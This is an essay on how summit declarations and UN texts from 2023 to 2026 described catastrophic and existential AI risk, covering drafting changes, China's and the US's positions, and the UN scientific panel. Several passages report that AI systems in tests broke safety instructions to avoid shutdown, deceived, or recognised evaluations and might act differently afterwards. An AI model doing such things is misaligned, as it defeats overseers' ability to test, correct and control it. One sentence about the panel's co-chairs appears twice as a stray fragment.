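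The final text kept "catastrophic" but dropped "dangerous" entirely. The biggest change was the removal of AI safety researchers' most alarming claim, that an AI system might try to gain influence for itself. They had argued for years that systems with many different goals might do this, because power helps with almost any goal. The replacement still uses the researchers' vocabulary, "alignment with human intent", but it could refer to the same scenario or just to a program that malfunctions.

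Nobody who took part in the drafting appears to have explained publicly who asked for these changes. The European Commission wanted the text to be consistent with the EU's AI law, but the draft already mentioned loss of control, which was one of the Commission's concerns. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an insiders' account. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was one of its main authors, and organisers of earlier summits came to a workshop for it. The paper explains how hosts used their freedom to shape the meetings, but not how any sentence was negotiated.

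The key sentence in the adopted declaration begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes this potential to "the most significant capabilities" of frontier AI models. Deliberate harm covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon, and unintentional harm covers the control problems described earlier in the same paragraph. The governments say they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mention that AI could amplify disinformation.

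The declaration hedges its claim. "Potential" limits the claim to what could happen, "even" presents catastrophe as the extreme case, and the text doesn't define "catastrophic". A cyberattack that blacked out several cities might qualify, though it would fall far short of a global catastrophic risk, and further still of an existential one. The declaration doesn't contain the words "existential" or "extinction".

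The commitments are weaker than the warning. Governments call it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and how to address them. They resolve to identify and understand those risks and "as appropriate act", and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. The text does not mention the pause that FLI proposed.

An earlier paragraph of the declaration calls fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important". This matched American priorities. US Vice President Kamala Harris's office had helped to get civil society leaders invited. Quartz reported that on the summit's first day she gave a speech in London calling for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks. She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly person to lose their health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The word "existential" is ambiguous in the same way in climate diplomacy,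 where it can refer to a threat to a single island state.

### How China came to sign

China's signature made the Bletchley text more than an agreement among allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, calls Britain's decision to invite China politically difficult but correct, because Britain needed China's participation to address catastrophic harms. British ministers tried to limit the political damage. According to Fortune (2023), Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden welcomed China's attendance but said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions with "like-minded countries".

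Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage on the first day with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Clifford called it "a remarkable moment". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu also attended the closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged his attendance at the time.

The Chinese government has not published its reasons for signing. Wu told delegates that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. The declaration partly supports this, because it welcomes help for developing countries and lets each government classify risks in its own way. Signing also required very little of China, because the declaration was not binding. In return, China got a seat at a meeting on a strategic technology in a year when the United States was tightening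 controls on exports of advanced chips.

Concern among Chinese scientists may also have helped. Several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". Their signatures are evidence that the idea had support in China, but not that they persuaded Beijing to sign the declaration.

### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

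The governments that met at Bletchley agreed to meet again, and the series continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G7 had worked in parallel since its own summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers two days before Bletchley. The strongest descriptions of risk in these texts are as follows:

| Date | Text | Who agreed to it | Strongest risk phrase |
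|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | the G7 countries and the EU | models "making copies of themselves" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, without China, and the EU | "severe risks", including systems able to "evade human oversight" |
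| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | "severe risks" that would be "intolerable" |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | 58 countries, without the US and UK, the EU and the African Union Commission | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 87 countries, including the US, UK and China, the EU and a UN agency | "potential security aspects" |

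The Hiroshima code lists dangers that companies should look for before and after they release a model. These dangers include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, and models that replicate themselves or train other models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes the code as a voluntary list of actions for every stage of a system's life. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the code is addressed to the people who build the systems and could check for these problems.

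The wording in Seoul was in some ways more serious than at Bletchley, though it no longer included "catastrophic". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces texts in which ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity" to escape human oversight, and mention deception, manipulation and "autonomous replication and adaptation". The word "propensity" is important because it concerns what a system tends to do, and it restores much of what disappeared from the Bletchley draft. The other severe risk they identify is meaningful help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

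The Seoul ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The companies promised to publish their own thresholds before Paris, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This promise is stronger than any in the series' government texts, though the companies would set the thresholds themselves and nobody could enforce them.

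Chinese officials attended the ministers' session in Seoul, but MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reports that China did not join the agreements. China does not seem to have explained why. Zhipu, a Chinese company, did sign the company commitments.

### What happened in Paris

The statement that governments signed in Paris in February 2025 does not include the thresholds (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It uses the word "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's effects on "information integrity". It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but does not report on those commitments or add to them.

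Leaders arriving in Paris had little chance to change this. A draft dated 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* published in full, matches the final text almost word for word. EU member states approved the statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The United States and Britain, which had done much to start the summit series, refused to sign the French summit's declaration. The Law Gazette notes that the American government gave no official reason, but *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance said of the summits' original subject that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to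 the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*.

Britain's reason for refusing to sign was nearly the opposite of the American one. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson who said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address hard national security questions. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify anything in the text that Britain disagreed with.

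Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement is plausible on its own, since the statement said almost nothing about security. It looks weaker because Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration has a short section on the security of AI systems, but it mentions neither national security nor global governance, the two subjects Britain had complained about. Alliance politics probably influenced Britain's decision in Paris, although nobody has published evidence of pressure from Washington.

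FLI had urged governments not to sign. Afterwards its president, Max Tegmark, told Euronews (2025) that countries had rejected the statement because it was weak. His explanation agrees with the British account but not with the American one, because Vance would have found a firmer text on AI safety even less acceptable.

### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses "voluntary" ten times but does not contain "risk", "safety" or "catastrophic". At Bletchley, governments had called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "potential risks". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The similar phrasing may be coincidental, but the comparison shows how far the language had moved in a little over two years.

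The preamble states that today's choices will shape the AI-enabled world that "future generations will inherit", a phrase that would have pleased advocates for people not yet born. Much as they had in the UN declaration, governments could include the phrase without accepting that AI might prevent those generations from existing.

India had more or less settled the wording by 10 February, the date on a nearly identical draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund as endorsing the declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. Companies also made new voluntary commitments. These dealt with data on how people use AI, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed* (2026)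 reports, and did not add to the Seoul promises on severe risks.

### Why the warnings faded

The increase in the number of countries involved does not adequately explain why they did not keep even a general sentence about catastrophic harm, although larger groups usually agree on blander texts. In Seoul, the statement signed by 27 countries and the EU was much more specific about danger than the one signed by 10 countries and the EU. All 193 UN members later accepted a sentence about "existential risks" in the Pact. Having more countries involved may, however, have made it harder to agree on thresholds.

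The host governments' aims explain more. The summits had no permanent staff or fixed membership, so the host decided who came and what they discussed. Britain limited its meeting to about 100 people and concentrated on frontier AI. South Korea, which organised the Seoul summit with Britain, made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety. France invited more than 1,000 participants to its summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in its AI industry. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an attendee's account for RUSI, a London defence institute, says that delegates heard the same message in the opening address and that companies' safety frameworks were discussed in hotels elsewhere in the city.

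France had chosen a broader agenda for the summit before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that a working group of 29 states and various companies and organisations had prepared the summit's work on governance for seven months, so it must have started by about July 2024, before the American election. The new administration then made a return to the Bletchley language much less likely.

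Industrial competition affected most of the governments involved. *The Paris Summit*, published by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, attributes the move away from safety to the race between the United States and China, and describes Macron's announcements as an attempt to make Europe a third contender. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, wrote that national competition was replacing protection against global risks as the focus. Britain's focus changed as well. In November 2024 Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential threats, told Keir Starmer's new cabinet how AI might help a government short of money. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

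Developing countries had a different interest, since most have no company that could build a frontier model. They can do little directly to prevent a catastrophe caused by one, but they may lose a great deal if they cannot afford the computing power, data and skills that AI requires. New Delhi hosted the first summit of the series in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration proposes a charter for spreading access to AI resources and a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as widening the focus from frontier risks to development.

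Access and safety need not compete. People in poor countries would suffer from an engineered pandemic too, probably with fewer vaccines and hospital beds. But a summit lasts only a few days, and its host wants an agreement at the end. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a core group would negotiate on the most advanced AI and a wider group would discuss its public benefits. None of the 16 members of their provisional core group was from Africa or Latin America, and they acknowledged that any such selection could look exclusive or biased. A government left out of the core group might reasonably object to having no say over a danger that supposedly threatens everyone. Neither France nor India adopted the plan.

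### The International AI Safety Reports

Experts continued to discuss extreme risks in a series of reports that began with the same summit. In its preparatory papers for Bletchley, Britain had proposed an annual "state of the science" review, for which participating countries would nominate experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who had signed both open letters, became its chair. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

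The first full report covers bias, fraud and job losses as well as biological weapons and loss of control. It records disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly improbable but so severe that it deserves attention. All three views would be hard to include in a diplomatic text, but a scientific review can explain each one and what evidence might settle the question.

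Panels of experts wrote the reports, which governments supported but did not negotiate. The experts had the final say over the content, unlike the writers of the UN climate panel's summaries. This independence probably helped keep extreme risks in the reports after the declarations dropped them, but it also made the findings easy to ignore. Ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim version and looked forward to the next. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the reports, though the Paris statement endorses a separate scientific panel at the UN.

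### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

By late 2026 the most prominent statements about controlling AI came from meetings between the United States and China, the two countries that led its development. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that, after a summit that month, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

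US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The two governments had been clearer in November 2024, when both published accounts in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

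"Human control" can mean at least two things here. The first is control over how armed forces use a machine that works as instructed, such as a rule that an officer must approve a strike. The second is control over a system that might deceive its operators or copy itself without permission. The Seoul ministers were worried about this second danger, which an officer's approval would not prevent. China's and Trump's phrases are both broad enough to cover either danger, and neither government has specified which it meant. The incident channel could be useful in both cases because it would let one government warn the other quickly without first agreeing on how serious the worst outcome might be.

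## AI catastrophe in UN speeches, resolutions and expert reports, from 2023

Unlike the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, the UN's warnings about AI catastrophe have come almost entirely from people speaking for themselves or a small group: Guterres, a few invited scientists and two expert panels. The General Assembly adopted four main texts on AI between March 2024 and August 2025, all without a vote. None of them mentions human extinction, a loss of control over AI or a global catastrophe caused by AI.

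### Guterres and the developers' warning

On 12 June 2023, at a press conference about disinformation, Guterres said that the designers of generative AI had declared it "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He urged the world to take them seriously. He was almost certainly referring to the Center for AI Safety's statement, published 13 days earlier. His version was stronger, because the signatories had not said that the two risks were equally large.

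Britain presided over the Security Council in July 2023 and called its first meeting on AI. Guterres told members that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", according to the official record (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He said governments would be failing present and future generations if they did nothing. He argued that the Charter's concern for succeeding generations gave the UN a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, including AI. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, inspired by models such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

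On both occasions Guterres attributed the existential claim to AI developers, which let him raise it without endorsing it. But he warned about misuse in his own name, telling the Council that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction".

Six months later, Guterres's exact phrase, "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", appeared in the zero draft of the Pact for the Future, where it referred to risks in general rather than to AI. This is a closer match than the wording of *Our Common Agenda*, and it makes his office a still more likely source, although two drafters could have chosen such ordinary words independently.

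### How the Security Council's members answered

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of two experts who spoke after Guterres. He compared making AI systems to building engines without understanding combustion, and asked governments to develop tests for misuse and safety flaws. He did not mention extinction, although the head of Anthropic had signed the May statement.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another signatory, said that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction." In the near term, he worried that AI could exploit human weaknesses without understanding what death is. In the long term, he argued, nobody had given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect people, and finding one might take decades.

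China came closest of the permanent members to discussing loss of control. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also complained that developed countries formed "exclusive small clubs" and obstructed other countries' technology, presumably referring to American export controls.

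Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. Its representative called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial", said that experts would need years to establish what the risks were, and opposed any supranational oversight body. The American representative spoke about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, and mentioned nothing more extreme. This is only weak evidence that the United States did not believe in more extreme risks, because it accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley less than four months later.

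Only two governments, both from developing countries, used the word "existential". Ecuador applied it to the use of robots in war, and also described the alignment problem as making sure that AI's discoveries serve people instead of destroying them. Mozambique proposed that governments negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. This was a sensible way to handle disagreement about the risk, since a sceptical government could accept the proposal without changing its mind. But Mozambique did not say what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

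These statements make it hard to treat extreme AI risk as purely a rich-country concern. Brazil and Ghana objected more to the venue, because both thought the wider UN membership should lead on AI. Brazil warned against "overly" treating AI as a security matter, but it also wanted a stern warning about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. The Council did not adopt anything at the meeting.

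The choice of speakers at later meetings depended heavily on which country was presiding. In December 2024, under an American presidency, the Council heard from Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics about existential risk from AI. In September 2025, under South Korea, it heard from Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about that risk for years. Speaking about the use of force, Guterres told the 2025 meeting that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, replied that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

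### What the General Assembly agreed in 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution. It concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and excludes military uses. In it, governments recognise that badly designed or malicious AI could hold back development, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, undermine reliable information and violate privacy. They also recognise that such AI could increase "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", a phrase broad enough to cover both an engineered pandemic and an attack on a hospital's computers.

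American diplomats had accepted much stronger wording at Bletchley. At the UN they wanted consensus and had made development their theme, so they had little reason to start an argument about catastrophe. There is no public sign that anyone proposed such language and had it rejected. The resolution encourages testing and risk reduction before developers release a system, and a laboratory could apply that advice to dangerous capabilities the text does not mention.

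China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries with AI skills, infrastructure and access. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which supports China's case against export controls. The main danger it describes is that poorer countries will fall further behind.

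The Global Digital Compact, which governments annexed to the Pact that September, covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. Sweden and Zambia ran the negotiation and issued a zero draft in April. The Simon Institute had hoped in 2022 for a passage on the safety of very advanced AI, but the Compact has none. In the closest sentence to this, governments recognise that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This wording is broad enough to cover both extinction and unemployment.

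The Compact was more important for the institutions it promised. The zero draft included a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Governments kept both in the adopted text, but broadened the panel's task from mainly assessing risk to assessing "impact, risk and opportunity".

### Military AI in the Pact

The area where governments came closest to binding rules was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The zero draft would have committed governments to concluding "without delay" a treaty banning some of these weapons and regulating the rest, and to developing "norms, rules and principles" for the design and use of military AI.

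In the adopted Pact, governments promise to advance discussions towards an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", and to "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities of military AI. The first promise still has a goal, an instrument that could be a treaty. The second is much weaker than the January version because governments could go on assessing indefinitely. Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026, and in July of that year he was still asking for controls.

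The headings also changed. Rev.2, published in July 2024, had one action on the "potential risks" of new technologies and a separate one on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI. The final Pact has a single action for governments to seize the opportunities of new technologies and address the risks "posed by their misuse". Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, so a system that escaped its operators' control while they were using it as intended would not obviously count.

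In July 2023 Guterres had also asked governments to agree that humans must always control nuclear weapons, and suggested they do so at the Summit of the Future. Neither the zero draft nor the adopted Pact contains that principle. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Mexico led it and accepted a vote rather than requiring consensus. This allowed the sponsors to get a specific and very dangerous use of AI into a resolution, but most nuclear-armed states, which are best placed to act on it, did not support it.

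### The advisory body's compromise

Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members serving in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a Spanish minister, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. The members' worries about AI differed widely. They included Yi Zeng; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and the Future of Life Institute; Marietje Schaake, who had criticised the attention paid to superintelligence before the Bletchley summit; and executives from OpenAI and Microsoft.

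"Governing AI for Humanity", the December 2023 interim report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, acknowledged concern about "uncontrollable or uncontained AI" and the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence. It added in brackets that there were "debates over whether and how to assess such threats". This wording accommodated both sides of the members' disagreement by mentioning the risk without requiring anyone to endorse it. The members also called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who was vulnerable. That approach works well for discrimination or job losses, where some groups are clearly more exposed, but is less helpful for a danger that everyone would share.

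For the final report, in September 2024, the body surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The report singled out six areas:

| Area | Experts concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
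| Inequality, such as wealth and power in few hands | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |

Loss of control over AI systems is not among them. But the survey is poor evidence that experts dismissed this risk, because the question covered only 18 months. Someone who expected uncontrollable AI in ten years could truthfully have said they were not concerned. The respondents were also not a random sample of the field.

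The members made seven recommendations, including the panel, the dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They considered an international agency that could monitor and enforce rules but decided not to propose one yet. They left open that governments might need one if the risks became more serious. One weakness of this cautious position, which the Scientific Panel later described, is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

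### A panel that may not give advice

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution does not name any extreme risk. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's purpose, which is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close "the digital divides between and within countries".

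The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats thought the UN was exceeding its role, though two of the members are American. The panel elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

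Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as its co-chairs.

UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Its members can assess evidence but not recommend policies, and the resolution limits them to non-military AI. The UN's main scientific body on AI can therefore study only part of the interaction between AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology that Guterres called "deeply alarming" at the Security Council in 2023. It cannot examine AI in nuclear command or a state's use of AI to develop biological weapons.

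### What the panel found about loss of control

The preliminary report published on 1 July by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) goes much further than the advisory body had. The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not define "catastrophic", and its examples range from biotechnology to fraud, so readers can learn little from the word alone.

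The members report that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They are especially worried about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can do this, and can also deceive, might behave well during a safety test and differently after release, and the developer would have no way of knowing that the test result was unreliable.

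A second mechanism is that AI now helps build AI. The panel cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to develop controls for systems that might eventually outsmart people.

This evidence shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or how likely it is to end in disaster, and the panel gives no probability. Its members also say that AI is lowering the expertise a non-state group would need for biological weapons, but that the risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood.

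The body of the report contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". The co-chairs, speaking for themselves, went a little further in a UN press release. Ressa said that the risks "to our species" were too high, and Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. Guterres was milder than he had been in 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he said "Do not wait" but did not mention existential risk.

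The report is also not fully independent of earlier work. It repeatedly cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition of the series that began at Bletchley, which Bengio chairs. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as two separate findings. The panel does add a wider range of people, since members from Russia, China, India and several African countries broadly agreed with the text. However, they agreed as individuals, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

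### Geneva and the call for red lines

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The meeting was open to all 193 member states, and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, lists the recurring themes as AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. Loss of control is not on that list, although safe AI and human oversight were on the agenda.

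The consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who write submissions are not typical of the public, so the result is weak evidence of world opinion. It does help explain why experts' warnings have had so little effect on negotiated texts, since the governments that negotiate them mostly have other priorities.

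The United States sent working-level officials, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated declaration, so no government had to accept or reject any sentence about catastrophe. The next session is in New York in May 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues' account of a discussion among policy specialists, the Assembly has so far authorised only that further session, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

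Campaigners had asked for much more. On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates. They warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, that some systems had already behaved deceptively, and that meaningful human control would become harder to keep. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The organisers' examples of what to ban included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission.

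As of early December 2026, no such agreement appears to exist. Ressa and Bengio had meanwhile become co-chairs of a panel that is not allowed to recommend one. The panel's report contains evidence that supporters of red lines could use, particularly on deception and shutdown. But governments that dislike the idea can welcome the science and correctly point out that the panel made no proposals.

### Whether development should come first

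Many governments have a reasonable case for putting development and inequality ahead of extreme risks. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. It also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions on governing AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technologies "they neither develop nor fully control".

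This inequality is already causing harm. The panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry can address such errors by testing the software or paying for better data, but it can do very little about a frontier model built abroad. On this view, the UN should focus its limited attention on problems that most of its members face and have some power to solve.

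Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the dialogue as a response to unequal power between governments and among companies, civil society and local communities. If the countries that build AI define the main danger, they may also decide what to do about it, and restrictions on access would harm them less than anyone else. The United Arab Emirates raised a related concern in the Security Council in 2023, warning that overly rigid rules could hold back emerging countries.

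The reply is that dependence makes safety more important to these countries, because a government that imports a system it cannot inspect also gets that system's faults. The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that the global South is especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer ways to limit the damage. Wider access can also create danger. Models that anyone can download appeal to poorer countries, which can adapt them and use them without the risk that a foreign company will switch them off, but other users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model.

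Advocates of safety can add that extinction is irreversible, while a country that adopts AI five years late can still catch up. That argument is strong only if the risk is more than negligible, and sceptics can dispute that because the panel refused to estimate the risk. The argument also doesn't resolve how a poor country should divide its budget between clinics and AI safety.

The development case is therefore a much better guide to spending than a reason to leave loss of control out of UN resolutions, since adding a sentence on it would take almost no resources. The two aims also overlap. The panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one form of capacity-building, and a country with trained testers could check both whether a medical translation is accurate and whether a model evades its instructions. The Assembly has asked for more capacity in every AI text since 2024,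 but it has not yet named testing for loss of control as one use for that capacity.

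## How much the advocates mattered

Advocates for reducing existential risk had contacts in the Secretary-General's office and co-wrote at least one UN paper. How much they changed is harder to establish, because there are three other plausible explanations for the new language. UN officials may have been carrying out plans of their own. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and ChatGPT may have made everyone talk more about catastrophe. Or drafters may have taken the words from older climate and nuclear diplomacy. Each cause would have left somewhat different traces:

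| If this was the main cause | Timing | Phrasing | Access | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and advocates | new words soon after their meetings or submissions | distinctions that few people outside the field made | drafters took their advice | lost phrases return after they lobby |
| UN officials' own plans | new words when a mandate or a term of office begins | terms that suit the work of UN offices | officials choose whom to hear | governments cut whatever gives officials more power |
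| Shocks | a jump after each event, then a decline | words about the danger that has just appeared | officials look for new advisers | little resistance while memories are fresh |
| Climate and nuclear diplomacy | similar words in agreed texts before 2015 | "existential" applied to warming or nuclear weapons | island states and disarmament diplomats lead | disputes between the usual opponents |

The causes can also work together, for instance when a pandemic leads an official to ask a philosopher for advice.

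### Testing the four explanations

The researchers' contacts with the UN apparently began well before *Our Common Agenda*. Two weeks after the report came out, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER commented on a summary written for effective altruists, finm and ab (2021), *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. He wrote that he, Ord and others from CSER, FLI and similar groups had been in "active discussions" with relevant parts of the UN for more than five years. He wasn't sure how much he could appropriately say in public, but he believed Guterres had taken an interest.

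If he was right, the contacts began by 2016 but had little visible effect on UN wording for about four years. They seem to have mattered only once officials had a reason to use the advice. Governments gave them one in September 2020 by asking Guterres for a report on future challenges.

The phrasing of Guterres's 2021 report is the best evidence that the advocates mattered. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for existential risks and found 97 mentions, 67 of them about nuclear war. They found very little about existential risks as a category. A year later, Guterres wrote about them as a category and ranked them above merely catastrophic risks, as researchers do.

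The evidence that advocates influenced the wording is much weaker for the texts that governments negotiated. A phrase on fossil fuels was restored after climate campaigners protested its removal, but no published draft shows a phrase on existential risk being restored after advocates objected to its removal.

Officials' own plans explain the timing of *Our Common Agenda* fairly well. finm and ab point out that secretaries-general tend to introduce their main themes near the start of a term, and Guterres published the report less than four months before his second term began. The deletions are also consistent with officials pursuing their own aims. Governments removed the Emergency Platform and declined to request a Special Envoy, both of which would have given the Secretary-General's office more to do. Lynch reports that the United States and other important members of the Security Council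 effectively blocked the plan for the Trusteeship Council because they feared that reopening the Charter would invite other demands.

This explanation doesn't account for why officials chose existential risk in particular. They could have justified every one of those proposals with pandemics, climate change and the Charter's promise to succeeding generations. Most likely, officials decided to write a chapter on major risks, and the researchers influenced how they described the worst of them.

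The pandemic made such a chapter easy to defend, and Guterres used COVID-19 as his main example. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports that a senior government adviser said in late 2019 that the world would probably take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001. But the pandemic explains the demand for planning better than it explains the vocabulary, because a report inspired only by COVID-19 could have covered the next pandemic without mentioning extinction.

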